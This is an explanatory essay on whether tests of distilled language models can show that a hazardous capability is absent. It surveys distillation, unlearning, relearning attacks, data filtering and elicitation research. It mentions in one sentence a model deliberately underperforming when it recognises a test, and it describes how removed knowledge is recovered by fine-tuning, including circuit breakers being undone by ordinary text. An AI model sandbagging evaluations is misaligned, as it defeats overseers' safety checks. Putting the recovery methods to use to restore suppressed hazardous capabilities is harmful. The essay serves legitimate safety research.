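# Can capability evaluations on a distilled model show that a broad capability is absent?

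## Distillation, capability tests and what a claim of absence says

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a smaller model that costs less to run and keeps much of the larger model's ability. Before releasing a model, developers may test it for dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. A small student may well score low on these tests, and people disagree about what its developer can justifiably claim from a low score.

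Suppose a company distils its flagship model into a student small enough for a laptop, then gives the student a four-option multiple-choice test on hazardous biology. The student gets 27% right, where blind guessing would get 25%. The company would like to announce that the student lacks the knowledge. That would give it an inability argument, an argument that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. A company with a good inability argument has less need for other safeguards.

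In March 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma 3, a family of models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) are open, so anyone can download the models and train them further. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), every model in the family learned by distillation. The developers asked the models multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks, used a similar method for chemical hazards, and judged the models' knowledge in these domains to be low. They published no scores with that judgement, so a reader cannot tell whether "low" meant near chance or only lower than some bigger model.

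A small parameter count is no longer enough to show that a student model lacks a capability. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the smallest model, with an effective 2.3 billion parameters, scores 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scores 42.4%. The smaller model is still behind on MMLU-Pro, a broader knowledge test (60.0% against 67.6%), and some of its gain probably comes from a new mode in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

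### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in a training text. Distillation adds a teacher model to this process in one of two ways.

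In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's full probability distribution over next tokens. In sequence distillation, the teacher writes text and the student trains on that text alone. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) traces the logit method to a 2015 paper by Hinton and colleagues and the sequence method to Kim and Rush in 2016. Both are in current use. Gemma 3 was trained with logit distillation, and DeepSeek used sequence distillation to train smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning text from its R1 model.

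The sequence method needs much less access. Anyone who can send prompts to a model and save the replies can distil it, with or without the owner's consent. In *Adversarial Distillation*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the title phrase for covert copying by malicious actors, often in breach of the terms of use. It separates this from authorised distillation, where a company distils its own model or works under a permissive licence. The Forum worries that covert distillation may give the student the teacher's core capabilities without the accompanying safety measures.

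For logit distillation, the standard loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is a weighted sum. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

At a single position in the text, with $p_S$ for the student's probabilities, $p_T$ for the teacher's and $x_n$ for the token that really comes next, the two terms are

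$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_S(x_n), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

The first term is next-token cross-entropy, which is large when the student gave the real next token a low probability and does not depend on the teacher. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher. It sums over every token $v$ in the vocabulary and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 trains the student only on the teacher's probabilities.

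Suppose the text is "The capital of Australia is Canberra". For the last word, the teacher gives Canberra a probability of 0.7, Sydney 0.2 and Melbourne 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The cross-entropy term is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and it only pushes Canberra up. The divergence term is about 0.09, and it also pushes Sydney down towards 0.2 and Melbourne down towards 0.1, so the student learns which wrong answers the teacher rates as more likely. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the total loss is about 0.39.

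He and colleagues also test the reverse divergence, which swaps the roles of teacher and student in the formula and so penalises the student for spreading probability over tokens that the teacher makes unlikely. A temperature setting can flatten both distributions so that unlikely tokens count for more. Because a vocabulary is large (about 262,000 tokens in Gemma 3), developers may use only some of the tokens at each position. Google DeepMind sampled 256 per position, weighted by the teacher's probabilities, and set the teacher's probabilities for the rest to zero. Sequence distillation has no divergence term, and the student minimises ordinary cross-entropy on text generated by the teacher.

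The formula doesn't specify the student's starting weights, or initialisation, which may be random or come from a model that has already been trained. He and colleagues started some one-billion-parameter students from random weights and trained them on 100 billion tokens. They started others from a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained them on 60 billion more. DeepSeek's students were pretrained Qwen and Llama models, which it then trained on R1's text. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that the choice of initialisation largely determines whether an unwanted capability survives distillation.

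A fact about a virus can reach a student through its starting weights, the text it trains on, or the teacher's probabilities. Removing the fact from the teacher blocks only the last of these routes. Whenever $\alpha$ is below 1, the student can still learn facts from the text that the teacher doesn't know, and a pretrained student may already hold facts that appear nowhere in the distillation data.

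### What a test score measures

The student's 27% measures performance, meaning what the model did on one set of questions under one set of conditions, but the company wants to make a claim about a capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account, from Harding and Sharadin, on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) gives a version that is easier to apply to a language model, on which the model must reliably succeed when its output is best described as directed at the task. On either version, a capability concerns what the model would do, and a failed attempt doesn't necessarily mean that the capability is missing. Evaluators have to infer the capability from performance on a variety of tasks.

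A model can miss a question even when it has the capability being tested. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists unstable generation, ambiguous wording and faults in the program that reads the answers as possible causes, and warns against treating any single failed item as a capability failure. Averaging over several hundred questions removes most of the noise from unstable generation, but it doesn't correct the error when the answer-reading program accepts only a letter and the model always writes out the whole option.

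A score near chance also doesn't show that a student model has learned nothing. A student that could answer one question in forty and guessed the rest would average about 27%. On a test of a few hundred questions, a student that guessed every answer would quite often score about the same.

Scores near chance can be suspiciously low. WMDP-Bio is a public four-option test on biology related to biological threats. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full question set, a strategy that requires no knowledge of biology. If a student model scores 27% on the same questions, worse than this strategy, that may be a sign that it handles the multiple-choice format badly. If so, the score is weak evidence about its knowledge of biology.

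A model may also have a capability and seldom use it. After the main training, developers usually train a model further, partly to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Lee and colleagues describe such training as discouraging the use of unwanted capabilities on common inputs while leaving the capabilities intact, so that a cleverly worded prompt or a little retraining can bring them back. Refusal rates therefore measure a tendency. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon's evaluation of one of its smaller models, measures both capability and tendency. Some of its tests cover knowledge and planning. Others use expert-written prompts about particular chemicals to check whether the model refuses the dangerous ones. On dangerous queries, the evaluation reports a stronger "safety posture" for Nova 2.0 Lite than for the older Nova Premier,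 but this result doesn't show how much chemistry the model knows.

Much of the testing is also narrower than the capabilities people fear. A narrow benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that samples a small part of a field, while a broad capability, such as competence in virology, is made of many skills and facts across the field. Developers define their danger thresholds in broad terms. Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is a model that can give expert-level, interactive instruction that enables a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a family of much larger models, the threshold is significant help to a poorly resourced actor that substantially increases the ability to cause a mass casualty event. *Gemini 2.5* links its narrow tests to this threshold by assuming that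 the multiple-choice questions cover the type of information a malicious actor would need, though that information would not be enough. If that is right, a model that cannot answer the questions is less likely to be able to cause severe harm. Whether the questions in use sample what such an actor would need is disputed.

How hard the evaluators try also matters. Elicitation is the prompting, reasoning time, tools or extra training they use to draw out a model's best performance, and it can change a score substantially. One of the larger Gemma 4 models scores 8.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and 17.2% with the same weights when it can search for information. The methods O'Brien and colleagues tried included putting sixteen sample questions with their answers into the prompt.

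Lee and colleagues also retrained their models on the missing subject for 500 steps at several learning rates, and counted the run that recovered the most. They compared the speed of recovery with that of a model that had never learned the subject. A model that recovers much faster than this baseline probably retained some of the capability. Researchers use such comparisons, called relearning tests, chiefly to check unlearning, which is training meant to remove a chosen capability from a model.

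A model has a clean result when it does not show the capability that a test is meant to detect. ("Pass" would be ambiguous, because a model can pass a biology test by getting the biology right.) A clean result from a single plain prompt supports a very different claim from one that holds after days of retraining.

### How much a claim of absence claims

"The model lacks this capability" can mean at least three things, and they differ in strength.

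The weakest claim is that the model did not show the capability on these tests. This is a claim about an observed result, so anyone with the model and the questions can check it. The Gemma 3 result is of this kind. Google DeepMind worded its conclusion as a statement about the models' knowledge, but the evidence it describes for that conclusion is a set of multiple-choice answers, and it doesn't mention trying to draw out more by retraining.

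A stronger claim is that nobody can reach the capability with a stated amount of effort. O'Brien and colleagues make such a claim about 6.9-billion-parameter models that they trained from scratch, without distillation, on data from which they had removed text on hazardous biology. They then attacked the models by fine-tuning them (training them further) on biothreat-related text. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this, which took roughly 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors. The claim doesn't cover attackers with more resources or other methods. When the researchers combined fine-tuning with prompts that contained a passage with the answer, none of their defences held.

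The strongest claim is that the capability is not stored in the weights. O'Brien and colleagues also make this claim when they write that their filtered models "lack internalized dangerous knowledge". Evaluators have to infer what is stored in a model from what went into its training as well as from the tests. The claim is narrower than it may sound, because a model that has not stored the knowledge may still be of real help to someone who supplies the documents. The same filtered models answered well when the relevant passage was in the prompt, because they could still read and use biology that they had never learned.

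The company with the 27% student announced that the model lacks the knowledge, which is the strongest of these claims, but it has evidence only for the weakest, that the model did not show the knowledge on this test. There are three main views on whether the company could ever justify the strongest claim. The most optimistic is that a developer can show that a distilled student lacks a capability, provided that the distillation and the tests are of the right kind. The most sceptical is that no test can show that a capability is absent. The third is that a developer may claim absence, but only within limits stated with the claim.

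## The case that a distilled student can be shown to lack a capability

People who hold the optimistic view interpret a student's test scores in light of how it was trained. Random weights contain no knowledge of biology, so a student that starts from them and trains only on a teacher's outputs must get everything it knows about biology from those outputs. If the outputs no longer show any knowledge of hazardous biology, the student had nowhere to learn it, and a low score means that the knowledge is missing. In a student that started from pretrained weights, the same score could mean that the knowledge is there but hidden.

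When Lee and colleagues presented their work on LessWrong, a discussion forum, one reader compared the idea to an algebra teacher who pretends not to know algebra, so the class won't learn any, no matter how much the teacher knows.

In his personal essay *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee, that work's first author, explains why he thinks pretrained weights retain hidden capabilities. On his account, training compresses the data into weights that help with prediction, and the same weights support many behaviours at once. Most unlearning methods change these weights very little. They suppress the link between a question and its answer but leave the underlying structure in place, so a little further training restores the link. A student trained from random weights never builds that structure. Lee says he has no formal argument that this must be so, only consistent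 experimental evidence.

If he is right, a developer could make an inability argument for a distilled student that it couldn't make for a model that had only gone through unlearning.

### Two students with the same outputs

Lee and colleagues designed an experiment to separate what a model outputs from what it has stored. They used Korean as a stand-in for a dangerous capability, training a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a comparison model of the same design on the English alone. In a parallel experiment with 300-million-parameter models, the unwanted capability was multiplication and division. One model trained on all four arithmetic operations, mixed with English text, while its comparison model got only addition and subtraction. The multiplication and division problems were easy equations or short word problems that used whole numbers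 from 1 to 20, with no remainders in division.

The researchers then used logit distillation to train two students to copy the comparison model. The pretrained student started from the weights of the model that had learned Korean, and the fresh student started from random weights. Both trained on English and Korean documents, but their target at each position was the comparison model's probabilities rather than the actual next token, so they could learn only to predict Korean as badly as the comparison model, which had never been trained on it.

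Both students matched the comparison model almost perfectly. Anyone testing the three models on ordinary English or Korean text would have seen nearly the same outputs and recorded the same clean result for each.

The researchers then ran a 500-step relearning test, which for Korean used about 8 million tokens of text. The pretrained student recovered Korean quickly, while the fresh student learned it slowly, at close to the pace of the comparison model. The arithmetic models behaved the same way, and the pattern held at all ten learning rates the researchers tried.

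This result makes it hard to infer absence from test scores alone, because two models with the same scores differed in what they had kept. In the abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, Lee and colleagues conclude that training can change a model's behaviour drastically and leave its capabilities intact. But the result also supports the view that absence can be shown. A developer who knows that the student started from random weights, and who also runs a relearning test, has evidence that the score doesn't provide.

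Unlearned models can differ in the same hidden way even without distillation. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares two unlearning methods at points where the models score almost identically on the removed subject, then retrains each model and tests it on held-out questions. One method, which adds a step targeting minor components of the model's internal representations, consistently let less of the knowledge return. Held-out questions matter because a model that improves only on the retraining material may have learned it during retraining.

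A model may learn an easy skill quickly even if it starts without it. The arithmetic comparison model, whose training included no multiplication problems, reached 50% accuracy on multiplication and division under the same 500-step attack. Without that figure, an evaluator who saw a student reach 50% might conclude that the skill had been present but hidden before the attack.

### From an ideal teacher to an unlearned one

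The comparison model was an ideal teacher because it had no hidden capability. A company that starts from its flagship model has no such teacher and would have to make one by unlearning. Lee and colleagues tried three ways of doing this.

Gradient Difference adjusts the weights to raise the loss on unwanted text and lower it on wanted text, so it minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$$

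Maximising Entropy replaces the first term with one that pushes the model's predictions on unwanted text towards equal probability for every token. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when the text is unwanted and holds them near their original values otherwise.

Maximising Entropy removed the target capabilities from the teachers most cleanly. It cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.75% to 1.25%, but also lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to 79.5%. It raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38 and hardly changed the loss on English. A loss of 12.38 is roughly that of a model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens.

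All of the unlearned models relearned the missing subject quickly. The researchers then distilled each one into a fresh student of the same architecture, again using the full mixture of text and only the teacher's probabilities as targets. These students relearned much more slowly, and in some cases their relearning curves came close to those of a comparison model that had never trained on the subject. The weakest result came from RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher still got 6.75% of multiplication and division problems right and had fallen to 61.5% on addition and subtraction. Its student resisted relearning more than the teacher did, but less than the other students did. Lee and colleagues suggest that a teacher with a poor balance between what it keeps and what it loses produces a poorer student.

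The method requires less labelling than filtering the training data, which means deciding whether each document in the pretraining data contains the unwanted subject. Lee and colleagues needed such labels for less than 0.01% of the data to carry out the unlearning. However, full distillation into a fresh student took about as much computation as training a filtered model from scratch, which one author said surprised her. She suspected that the team had left the temperature setting at 1, which may slow distillation, and had trained the original models too briefly.

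### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues tried a compromise between keeping the old weights and starting again. They call it UNDO, short for Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs. They first unlearn the capability, then damage the unlearned model's weights, and finally repair the damaged copy by distilling the undamaged model into it. The formula for the damage is

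$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ denotes the weights of the unlearned model, $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a network, and $\beta$ is the scale of the noise. The mixing coefficient $\alpha$ is unrelated to the $\alpha$ in the distillation loss. The student starts with the unlearned model's weights when $\alpha$ is 0, and with a random initialisation when $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1.

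Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the values Lee and colleagues used in their main comparison on the small models. If a weight is 0.50 and its noise value is 0.20, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20, or 0.212. Most of the change comes from shrinking the old weight, and in their experiments the amount of noise mattered much less than $\alpha$.

The repair ran until the student regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted subject or finished one pass through the pretraining data. More damage made the student harder to retrain, but repairing it took more compute. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 helped noticeably for Korean, while the arithmetic models needed at least 0.55.

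The researchers measured robustness on a scale from 0, for a student that relearns as well as the unlearned model, to 1, for one that relearns as little as a model trained on filtered data. At the strongest settings, UNDO matched the filtered model using 60–80% of the compute needed to train that model. Reaching 0.5 took around 30%. In the forum discussion of Lee and colleagues' paper, a critic called this "brutally expensive", since one might have hoped for near-perfect removal at 1% of the cost. The critic also said that a cheap, partial run could help a company decide whether a full distillation was worth the money.

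In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee says that enough damage is necessary for robust removal but does not guarantee it. The amount needed probably varies with the model's size, its training time and the capability. A developer would still have to run relearning tests on the finished student.

### The trial on hazard questions

Korean and small multiplication problems have little in common with biological weapons, so Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an openly available model from Google, using the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. They unlearned each subject with Maximising Entropy or RMU, applied UNDO, and then retrained the resulting models in seven ways, varying the data, the question format and the learning rate. The models that had gone through UNDO relearned more slowly than those that had only been unlearned, in both subjects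 and with both unlearning methods.

However, the settings were $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0$, so the formula added no noise and only shrank every weight by a quarter. This student began much closer to the pretrained student, which recovered Korean quickly, than to the fresh one. The trial shows that damage and distillation can slow relearning in a real model, but it doesn't test the claim about students with random weights.

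Lee and colleagues used so little damage because more would have cut too far into the model's general ability. The original Gemma-2-2B scored 55% on MMLU, a broad four-option knowledge test. After damage at an $\alpha$ of 0.25 and repair, it scored 49%. At 0.35 it scored 37%, and at 0.6, the setting that had worked so well on the small models, it scored 25%, the same as guessing. On average, the UNDO models in the hazard trial lost 4.88% on MMLU. Once the researchers took this loss into account, rival unlearning methods offered a similar trade-off between resistance to retraining and general ability.

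The researchers blame the shortage of data. They distilled on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the two trillion that Gemma-2-2B was trained on. At an $\alpha$ of 0.6, the small language models had needed about 35% of their original training data to recover. If the same share applied to Gemma-2-2B, the repair would take 700 billion tokens, more than two thousand times what they used. They point out that a large developer could afford this. Such a developer would also have the original data, but whether the repair would work is still a guess.

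Lee and colleagues also could not train a version of Gemma-2-2B that had never seen the hazardous material, because they did not have Gemma's pretraining data. Their evidence that UNDO slows relearning therefore comes from comparisons with other unlearned models, and it doesn't show how the student compares with a model that never saw the material. They used the complete WMDP question sets, and the biology set includes questions that a model can answer by picking the longest option, so some of the change in biology scores may have little to do with knowledge of biology.

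### What the teacher lets through

The small-model experiments offer only limited reassurance to the company with the 27% student. The argument for absence holds only if the teacher's outputs no longer convey the capability, and this company's teacher is its flagship model, which never went through unlearning and presumably knows a good deal of biology.

Leaving all hazardous biology out of the distillation text may not solve this. Lee and colleagues tried something similar in a preliminary experiment on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and the student still did well on the material they had removed. To explain why, they imagine a company with data centres in two places, one of them secret. The developer deletes every sentence about the secret site but keeps a harmless sentence about the other. At the place name in that sentence, the teacher gives high probability to both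 locations because it has learned about both. The student is trained to match those probabilities, so it learns the secret location too.

The same shortcut did work for English and Korean, where wanted and unwanted text look nothing alike. Hazardous virology closely resembles ordinary virology, so the children's stories are probably the better guide to that case.

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, found the same kind of leak in a much more tightly controlled experiment. They randomly assigned one of three labels to each point on a plane, so that a network could only memorise them, and trained a teacher until it got every label right. They then trained students on 60% of the points. Students that saw the plain labels got about 30% of the remaining points right, no better than chance, while students that saw the teacher's full probabilities got about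 50%. On a modular addition task, some students recovered every held-out answer that the teacher had memorised. The leak grew with the temperature used to flatten the teacher's probabilities. The networks were tiny and the teachers still held the knowledge, so the result doesn't refute the case for a properly unlearned teacher, but it does show that we can't assume a student lacks whatever its training text leaves out.

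The critic in the forum discussion of Lee and colleagues doubts that unlearning with RMU closes the leak. The critic suspects that an RMU model produces noise when it detects harmful text and otherwise behaves roughly like the original. If so, its probabilities on harmless text would still reveal the second data centre, and distilling it would be little better than filtering the distillation text. One of the paper's authors replied that she expected small differences on harmless text to matter a great deal. Neither side had run the experiment, and the critic claimed only about 60% confidence. The experiment looks easy to run, and the case for absence depends heavily on the result, since a real developer would have to rely on some unlearning method.

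Requiring a student to start from random weights rules out many students, including DeepSeek's, regardless of the teacher. Even a method that combines unlearning with distillation can fail this requirement. In *DUET*, Zhong, Yang and Zhu (2026) instruct a model to act as if it had never learned a subject, then distil the resulting behaviour into the same model without the instruction. The student is trained to match the raw scores of the teacher's most likely tokens, and it learns to refuse questions about Harry Potter or hazardous biology from only 100 or 200 queries. Zhong and colleagues report that it withstands prompts designed to reverse the unlearning. But it starts from the weights that held the knowledge, as the pretrained student did in the Korean experiment, so a relearning test would be much harder for it to withstand than a prompt.

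No one seems to have independently replicated the contrast between the pretrained and the fresh student, at any model size. In the main experiments, Lee and colleagues also used students with the same architecture as their teachers, while developers usually distil to get a smaller model. A smaller student has less room for hidden knowledge, so this difference may well favour the optimistic view, but the ordinary commercial case remains untested.

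The small models were also weak. The original language model had an English loss of 4.94, which is equivalent to a uniform choice among about 140 tokens at each step. A flagship model contains far more knowledge, and its probabilities can convey far more of it.

### Removing the subject before training

Better evidence that a model can lack a capability comes from work without distillation. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data were about seventy times the size of the Korean models and remained resistant through twenty times as many steps of retraining. The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on biothreat-related subjects. Their strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which eliminated 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A lighter version, for the last stage of training, sent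 flagged documents to a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. Neither version noticeably harmed performance on unrelated subjects.

A model's training history can matter more than its score, as a comparison with another safeguard shows. Circuit breaking is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Models with circuit breaking scored slightly lower on multiple-choice questions than the filtered models, so an evaluator with only those scores would have concluded that they knew less. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This quickly undid the circuit breaking and restored the hazardous knowledge without any hazardous text, but it did not change the filtered models' scores.

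Relearning tests need careful interpretation, because a student that improves after retraining may have recovered hidden knowledge, learned something new, or just become better at the test. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on biology documents that they had another model fill with errors, hoping to make the ignorance more durable. Scores on the hazard questions often went up. False documents should not teach true facts, and the researchers suspect that text that resembled real biology helped the models exploit shortcuts in the questions.

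O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can manage a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably manage several thousand more with few extra resources. They think good data may be harder to get, since building the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000. They also cite several earlier papers which argue that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that a model lacks the internal machinery for a harmful behaviour. The optimistic view of distilled students depends on this inference. O'Brien and colleagues released their models for others to attack, so follow-up tests could continue for years.

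Filtering may even become more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models across a hundredfold range of sizes, and the effect increased with scale. For the largest, they report a 7,000-fold compute slowdown in medicine, which means that the filtered model performed about as well in the subject as an unfiltered one would with a seven-thousandth of the computation. This suggests that filtering does not work only on small models. It is weaker evidence about distillation, where a teacher that knows medicine could restore the knowledge that the filter removed.

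A filter can also leave some knowledge of a subject in the training data, because that knowledge appears in articles on neighbouring subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compares a weak filter, which removed only biology articles from a model's Wikipedia training data, with a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. It also tests Selective Gradient Masking, which directs what the model learns about biology into a reserved set of parameters that a developer can later remove. This method gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping other knowledge than either filter. When some biology articles were mislabelled, it still removed more biology knowledge than filtering did, because those articles mostly changed the reserved parameters anyway. However, a developer has to choose the subject before training begins, so the method can't help a company that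 has already trained its flagship model.

All of these methods work best on a clearly defined subject. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise scientific knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents, but not tendencies such as toxicity, which need no precise knowledge. Similarly, one reply in the forum discussion of Lee and colleagues' work argues that unlearning should get harder as a capability becomes broader and more entangled with the rest of the network. Competence in virology includes facts that a developer might remove, but also the ability to read papers critically and work out why an experiment failed. Removing those skills from a teacher would probably make it a poor teacher of much else.

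## The case that no test can show a capability is absent

The Korean experiment showed that two students with nearly identical outputs can differ in what they have kept. Sceptics think that when a model fails a test, evaluators likewise can't tell whether it lacks the capability or they haven't found how to draw it out, and that more tests of the same kind can't settle which.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, make the general form of this argument in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They challenge a premise behind many safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. The premise is that if a model does not demonstrate a capability in evaluations, it probably can't cause harm with that capability. The paper is about AI systems in general,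 but an inability argument for a distilled student depends on the same premise.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

When a model succeeds at a task, evaluators have a lower bound on its capability. Barnett and Thiergart accept such results as conclusive, but warn that they may not carry over to other settings. For example, a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but may not do as well in real attacks, which don't come from a standard set.

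They deny that tests can give an upper bound, and a little notation makes the reason clear. Let $E$ be the set of all the ways in which someone might elicit a capability from a model, $s(e)$ the model's score under method $e$, and $t$ the score that counts as having the capability. The model has the capability if

$$\exists\, e \in E:\; s(e) \ge t$$

and lacks it if

$$\forall\, e \in E:\; s(e) < t$$

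A single success proves that the model has the capability. To prove that it lacks the capability, evaluators would have to try every method in $E$, including methods nobody has invented yet, and the company with the 27% student tried only one method.

Evaluators would need fewer methods if they knew they had found the best one, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to know this. In their main example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities (a common kind of memory error in software) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then ran the same model with new scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools and organises its work. The model exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. An evaluator who had taken 5% as an upper bound would have been badly wrong.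 But GPT-4 Turbo was a large model, so the example doesn't show that tests would underestimate a small student model by as much.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, reviews similar findings. In one, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that on certain agentic tasks, changing the elicitation method made much more difference than changing the model version. *Frontier Lag* concludes that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation method is really a claim about "a testing configuration". A failure reported without that description supports only the weakest kind of absence claim.

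Barnett and Thiergart also argue that in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a skill from material in its prompt without any change to its weights, makes it harder to show that a broad capability is absent. A model might be partly competent at several of the skills that make up a dangerous capability, and evaluators can't easily predict whether it could acquire the rest from its prompt. Even a model that narrowly fails a test of every component skill might reach the required level once it is given the right material. Barnett and Thiergart offer no experiment on this point, but later work on small models with documents is relevant.

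A model might also recognise that it is being tested and underperform on purpose, which would make a low score misleading.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states a milder version of the view. It says that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability, and it calls for research on better elicitation and on efficient ways to infer that a model has rare or suppressed capabilities. The word "yet" leaves open the possibility that better tests could rule one out. Barnett and Thiergart think more thorough testing can't solve the problem as long as evaluators measure capabilities only by observing behaviour.

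Barnett and Thiergart's argument covers only observed behaviour. They write that a failure to elicit a capability is not strong evidence of absence "on its own". Their argument therefore does not rule out the case built on random starting weights, which uses a student's training history as well as its scores. It counts heavily against the company with the 27% student, because that company has only a score as evidence.

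Another problem with the argument is that it becomes trivial if any amount of training counts as elicitation. Barnett and Thiergart list further training among the things that might turn a failure into a success. But a large enough network can learn almost any subject from enough data, so every such network would count as having almost every capability. Sceptics therefore need a way to distinguish eliciting a capability from teaching it, and relearning tests are one attempt to do this.

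A clean result can still be useful evidence, even though it doesn't prove that the capability is absent. Testing can't prove that a computer program has no bugs, but people reasonably trust a program that has passed a year of testing more than one that has passed a minute of it. How much weight a clean result deserves depends on how often a model that has the capability would fail the test anyway, and evaluators who can estimate that rate can calculate the weight. Since Barnett and Thiergart's paper, researchers have found several ways that a model with a capability can fail a test for it.

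### Facts that a model recalls only after reasoning

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied simple factual questions, such as "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" Written reasoning seems least likely to help with these questions because they have no steps to work through, so one might expect a model either to know the answer or not.

They used three models that can answer with or without reasoning: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Because the weights stay the same in both modes, any difference must come from how the model uses what it has stored. The researchers asked 1,000 questions from each of two question sets, without documents or search, and sampled up to 100 answers to every question. They then estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each answer is right with probability $p$,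 then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that gives the right answer one time in fifty has about an 87% chance of being right at least once in 100 tries (its pass@100), but only a 2% chance on a single try (its pass@1). An evaluator who asked once would almost always record a miss. Allowing repeated tries only makes sense for open questions, because a student guessing at random on a four-option question would be right at least once in ten tries about 94% of the time.

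Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets, and nearly doubled it for Qwen3-32B on one set. The gap between pass@k with and without reasoning often widened as $k$ grew. If reasoning had only made already likely answers more likely, the gap should have shrunk with more samples. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning gave the models access to facts they could almost never produce without it.

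To compare models, they averaged the relative improvement over all values of $k$ up to $N = 100$, giving more weight to the larger values:

$$\Omega(N) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k \cdot \dfrac{\text{pass@}k_{\text{on}} - \text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}{\text{pass@}k_{\text{off}}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} k}$$

Less capable models improved more, which Gekhman and colleagues take to mean that weaker models have more hidden knowledge. If so, testing small students without reasoning may miss much of what they know. However, the study tested only three models, and the weakest had 32 billion parameters, far more than a student that runs on a laptop. It also measured relative improvement, so a small absolute gain looks large when a model's starting score is low.

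Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Its accuracy with a single answer rose from 20.6% with reasoning off to 26.2% on one question set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. One copy of the sentence helped less than many, so the length itself mattered. But more filler eventually made the results worse, and no amount matched real reasoning.

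Related facts account for most of the rest. When Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned about Nepal, it listed the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from such reasoning, deleted any that revealed the answer, and gave the remaining facts to the same model with reasoning switched off. The model named the tenth king correctly when given the first nine, but had failed to do so without them. Across both question sets, giving the model these lists recovered most of the gain in pass@k.

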